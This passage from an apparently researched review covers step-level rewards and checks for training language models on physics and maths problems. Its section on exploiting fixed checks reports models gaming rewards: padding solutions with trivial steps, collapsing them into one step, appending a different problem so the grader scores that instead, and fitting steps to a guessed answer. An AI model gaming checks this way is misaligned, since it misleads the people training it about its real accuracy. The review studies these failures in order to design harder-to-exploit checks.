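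The best way to use a fixed number of attempts also varied by model. Yu compared 11 independent attempts with a sequence of one attempt, up to five plain retries and up to five retries with named checks. Independent attempts scored 10.3 points higher with DeepSeek-Chat and 9.0 points higher with MiniMax-M2.5, while the sequence scored 14.7 points higher with Qwen-Plus. The comparison isn't entirely even, because a series of retries ended at the first unreadable reply, which happened in about a third or more of cases, whereas independent attempts continued after one. It makes sense for anyone building a repair loop to test both methods on their own model.

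All these figures count certificates, so they may include repaired theories that satisfy every tested condition without being equivalent to their partners. The experiment didn't measure how many. Repair is also much harder with more than one error. In exploratory runs on 120 claims with two changes each, no method repaired more than 7%.

An error message for an ordinary worked solution can be more specific. A message such as "Step 3: 150 / 20.9 is 7.18, not 7.71" gives the model most of the correction. If the message is "The energy balance over the mixer is off by 125.4 kW", the model still has to find the cause, and it might remove the discrepancy by changing a flow that the problem specifies. The program should therefore compare the data in the new attempt with the data in the problem before it accepts the repair.

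### Rewarding steps during training

Most of the training studies here use the same basic method. A model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each receives a reward. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all solutions in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. This happens on hard problems when the reward depends only on the final answer, because often every solution is wrong.

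Rewarding individual steps can give a model more to learn from during training. Yang and colleagues used programs to test balances and other physical relations in a model's solutions, with eight solutions per problem. When they rewarded only the final answer, all eight solutions received the same reward in 29.9% of the groups, which left the model no differences to learn from. Adding the tests to the reward reduced this to 9.3%.

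The full reward is

0.4 M + 0.4 S + 0.2 A.

S is the share of tests that a solution passes, and A is the share of its final answers that are right. M measures how well the model described the problem's laws, variables and assumptions before solving it. A language model extracts these from the description and from a reference, and a program compares the two lists. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on two sets of physics problems, PhysReason and PHYSICS.

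| Training reward | PhysReason | PHYSICS |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 18.5% |
| Final answer only | 32.8% | 19.2% |
| Tests and final answer | 45.3% | 25.7% |
| Tests, problem description and final answer | 47.9% | 29.0% |

This is the largest reported gain from step rewards over answer rewards in physics, but the reward may not explain all of it. Before this training, the models learned from example solutions, which the team rewrote into a structured format for its own method but not for the model with the answer-only reward. Without any examples, the model trained with the full reward scored only 37.3% on PhysReason. A model rewarded by a language-model judge scored 31.4% under the same conditions, but Yang and colleagues don't report an answer-only result for this test. They do report one without examples on the 2026 AIME, where the model with the full reward scored 56.7% and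 the answer-only model 46.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

With these weights, a wrong solution can score up to 0.8 if it passes every test, while a right one that fails every test can score at most 0.6. In one case, the model calculated the bandwidth of an electrical circuit correctly but then simplified it to R/(2L) instead of R/L in its answer. The solution passed every test because none of them checked the final formula, so only the term A penalised the mistake.

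### When the extra rewards did harm

*Physics-R1*, by a different author, had the opposite result. Yang compared a reward for the final answer alone with one that also had terms for format, units, formulas and conservation. After the same amount of training, the answer-only model led by 8.9, 6.4 and 4.9 percentage points on three benchmarks and trailed by 0.7 on a fourth. The comparison used one training run per reward. Repeated answer-only runs varied a lot on the benchmark with the 8.9-point gap but much less on the other two where that model led, so the 6.4- and 4.9-point gaps are firmer evidence.

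The details of the reward explain much of the result. A solution received 0.15 if the program recognised every unit in it, whether or not the units fitted the equations. It received 0.20 if SymPy could read at least one fraction, and 0.10 for putting an answer in the required box. In Yang's example, the correct answer is 19.6 N. A solution that ended in 42.0 received 0.45 because it contained units and a readable fraction. One that ended in 19.8, just outside the 1% tolerance, received only 0.25 because it had units but no fraction. All the correct solutions in the example received 1, because the program capped the total at 1.

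The extra terms reversed the order of 14.3% of the pairs within groups, and 87% of these reversals were among wrong solutions. The tests by Yang and colleagues also distinguish between wrong solutions, but by recalculating physical relations. The two studies are compatible if step rewards help only when they measure whether a step is right, not whether it looks like physics. Nobody has yet tested this directly by training one model with both kinds of check.

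Two further studies add less evidence than their topics suggest. In *VERIFY-RL* (2026), which trained models on mathematics, partial credit for correct intermediate derivations added only 0.4 points to the result with SymPy-checked final answers. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, rewarded small models according to where their first error occurred. Their step checks come from GPT-4o, which compares the solution with a reference, so they aren't rule-based. The reward is

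e / (n + 1),

where e is the number of the first wrong step and n the number of steps. A solution to the water problem that uses the plain average in step 2 would get 2/7, or 0.29.

The model then received feedback suited to the error and tried again. For a calculation error, the feedback included the output of a Python program. In the best cases, the share of wrong answers with calculation errors fell from 56.9% to 23.5%, while the share with conceptual errors fell only from 89.7% to 68.7%. Jaiswal and colleagues did not compare their method with training on final answers alone, so the benefit of the step reward itself is unknown.

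### How a model can exploit a fixed check

Training tends to reinforce whatever earns the reward, including ways to earn it without solving the problem. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a resulting trade-off between rewards for final answers, which are reliable but give little information, and rewards from learned step scorers, which give more information but are easier to exploit.

Several teams have observed such exploitation, mostly of learned reward models. But the weakness is often in how the program combines the scores, so it would affect a rule-based check too.

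If the reward is the share of correct steps, a model can raise it by adding trivial ones. With one error in the six steps of the water problem, the share is 83%. Splitting the first addition into ten lines would raise it to 93%. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models did this by breaking simple operations into needless steps. When the reward instead divided the credit for each correct step by the number of steps, models put the entire solution into one step, which then received full credit. In another case, a model appended a different problem to its solution, and the reward model graded that problem instead. The training reward was perfect, but accuracy on test problems was close to zero.

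The formula of Jaiswal and colleagues has a similar loophole. If the solver restated the problem data in ten correct lines before making the same error, the error would be in step 12 of 16 and the reward would rise from 0.29 to 0.71.

Adding up step scores also caused trouble in *Stop Summation* (2025). In one case, the model wrote more steps of general deliberation and fewer that solved the problem. In others, it wrote a single step or none. In one training run, rewards and accuracy fell sharply after 365 updates. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trained models to read charts, a reward for length produced several identical steps.

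Models don't always exploit an obvious loophole in a reward. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) included a reward for writing at least three lines of reasoning, which a model could earn by padding its solutions. The trained model wrote an average of 6.5 lines in correct solutions to grade-school problems and 5.5 in wrong ones, and lines in the correct solutions contained arithmetic more often. Simple padding would probably not produce this pattern, although the audit couldn't rule out subtler tricks.

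A model rewarded only for its final answer can still guess the answer and fit its steps to it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that this kind of training encourages models to guess an answer and then test it, since a guess may earn a reward and giving up never does. This is a conjecture that the paper does not test with a training experiment. A loose tolerance can also reward solutions that use the wrong physics. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) accepts answers within 5% of a simulated value. As an example of a shortcut, it describes treating a block and the movable wedge under it as a single body, which ignores their relative motion but still gives a matching number.

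### Making the check harder to exploit

One remedy is to use a stricter test to accept solutions than to repair them. In 111 of Yu's 145 problems, the program compared combinations of up to three fields during the repair and up to five in the final check. The model never received the result of the final check, so it could not adjust its theory to fit. Yu also withheld the calculated values and rejected exact copies of the first theory, which would have passed every matching check. In the other 34 problems, the final check was the same as the earlier one, so only these last two safeguards applied.

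Testing an answer at several inputs makes a wrong answer less likely to pass by luck. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about seven billion parameters on final answers written as Python functions. A checking program typically runs each function on five sets of inputs, and every output must be within 0.000001 of the reference. The training improved the model's results on all their test sets, including TPBench. On TPBench and on problems adapted from human sources, it also worked better than training the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Some problems have no inputs to vary, so the program compares only one value.

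How a program combines step scores also matters. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, adding three easy steps that each score 0.9 raises the sum from 2.0 to 4.7 but leaves the lowest score at 0.2. *Stop Summation* therefore scores a solution by its worst step. Padding then can't raise the score, but a model can still leave steps out. Requiring a minimum number of milestones would limit that.

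Another option is to multiply the score for a physical check by the score for accuracy, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* does for programs that solve differential equations. A program that satisfies the equation but gives an inaccurate result then gets little credit, whereas adding the two scores would still reward it. The accuracy score has to allow partial credit, because if it were only 0 or 1, every wrong solution would again receive zero and the model would learn nothing from a group of them. The programs also run on hidden test cases, so the model can't write the expected outputs into them.

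*Chart-RVR* dealt with repeated steps by giving the reward for length in stages. This slows the growth in solution length but doesn't test whether the added text is useful. For worked solutions, giving no reward for length seems safer.

Whatever the reward, the team should measure the check again after training. Experts can label a random sample of the trained model's solutions, with extra from those that earned high rewards, and compare the check's precision and recall with their values before training. If the reward keeps rising but the experts find as many wrong steps as before, the model has learned to satisfy the check without making fewer errors. The team then needs to change the check before training continues, and to keep some expert-labelled problems out of training so that it can test the next version fairly.
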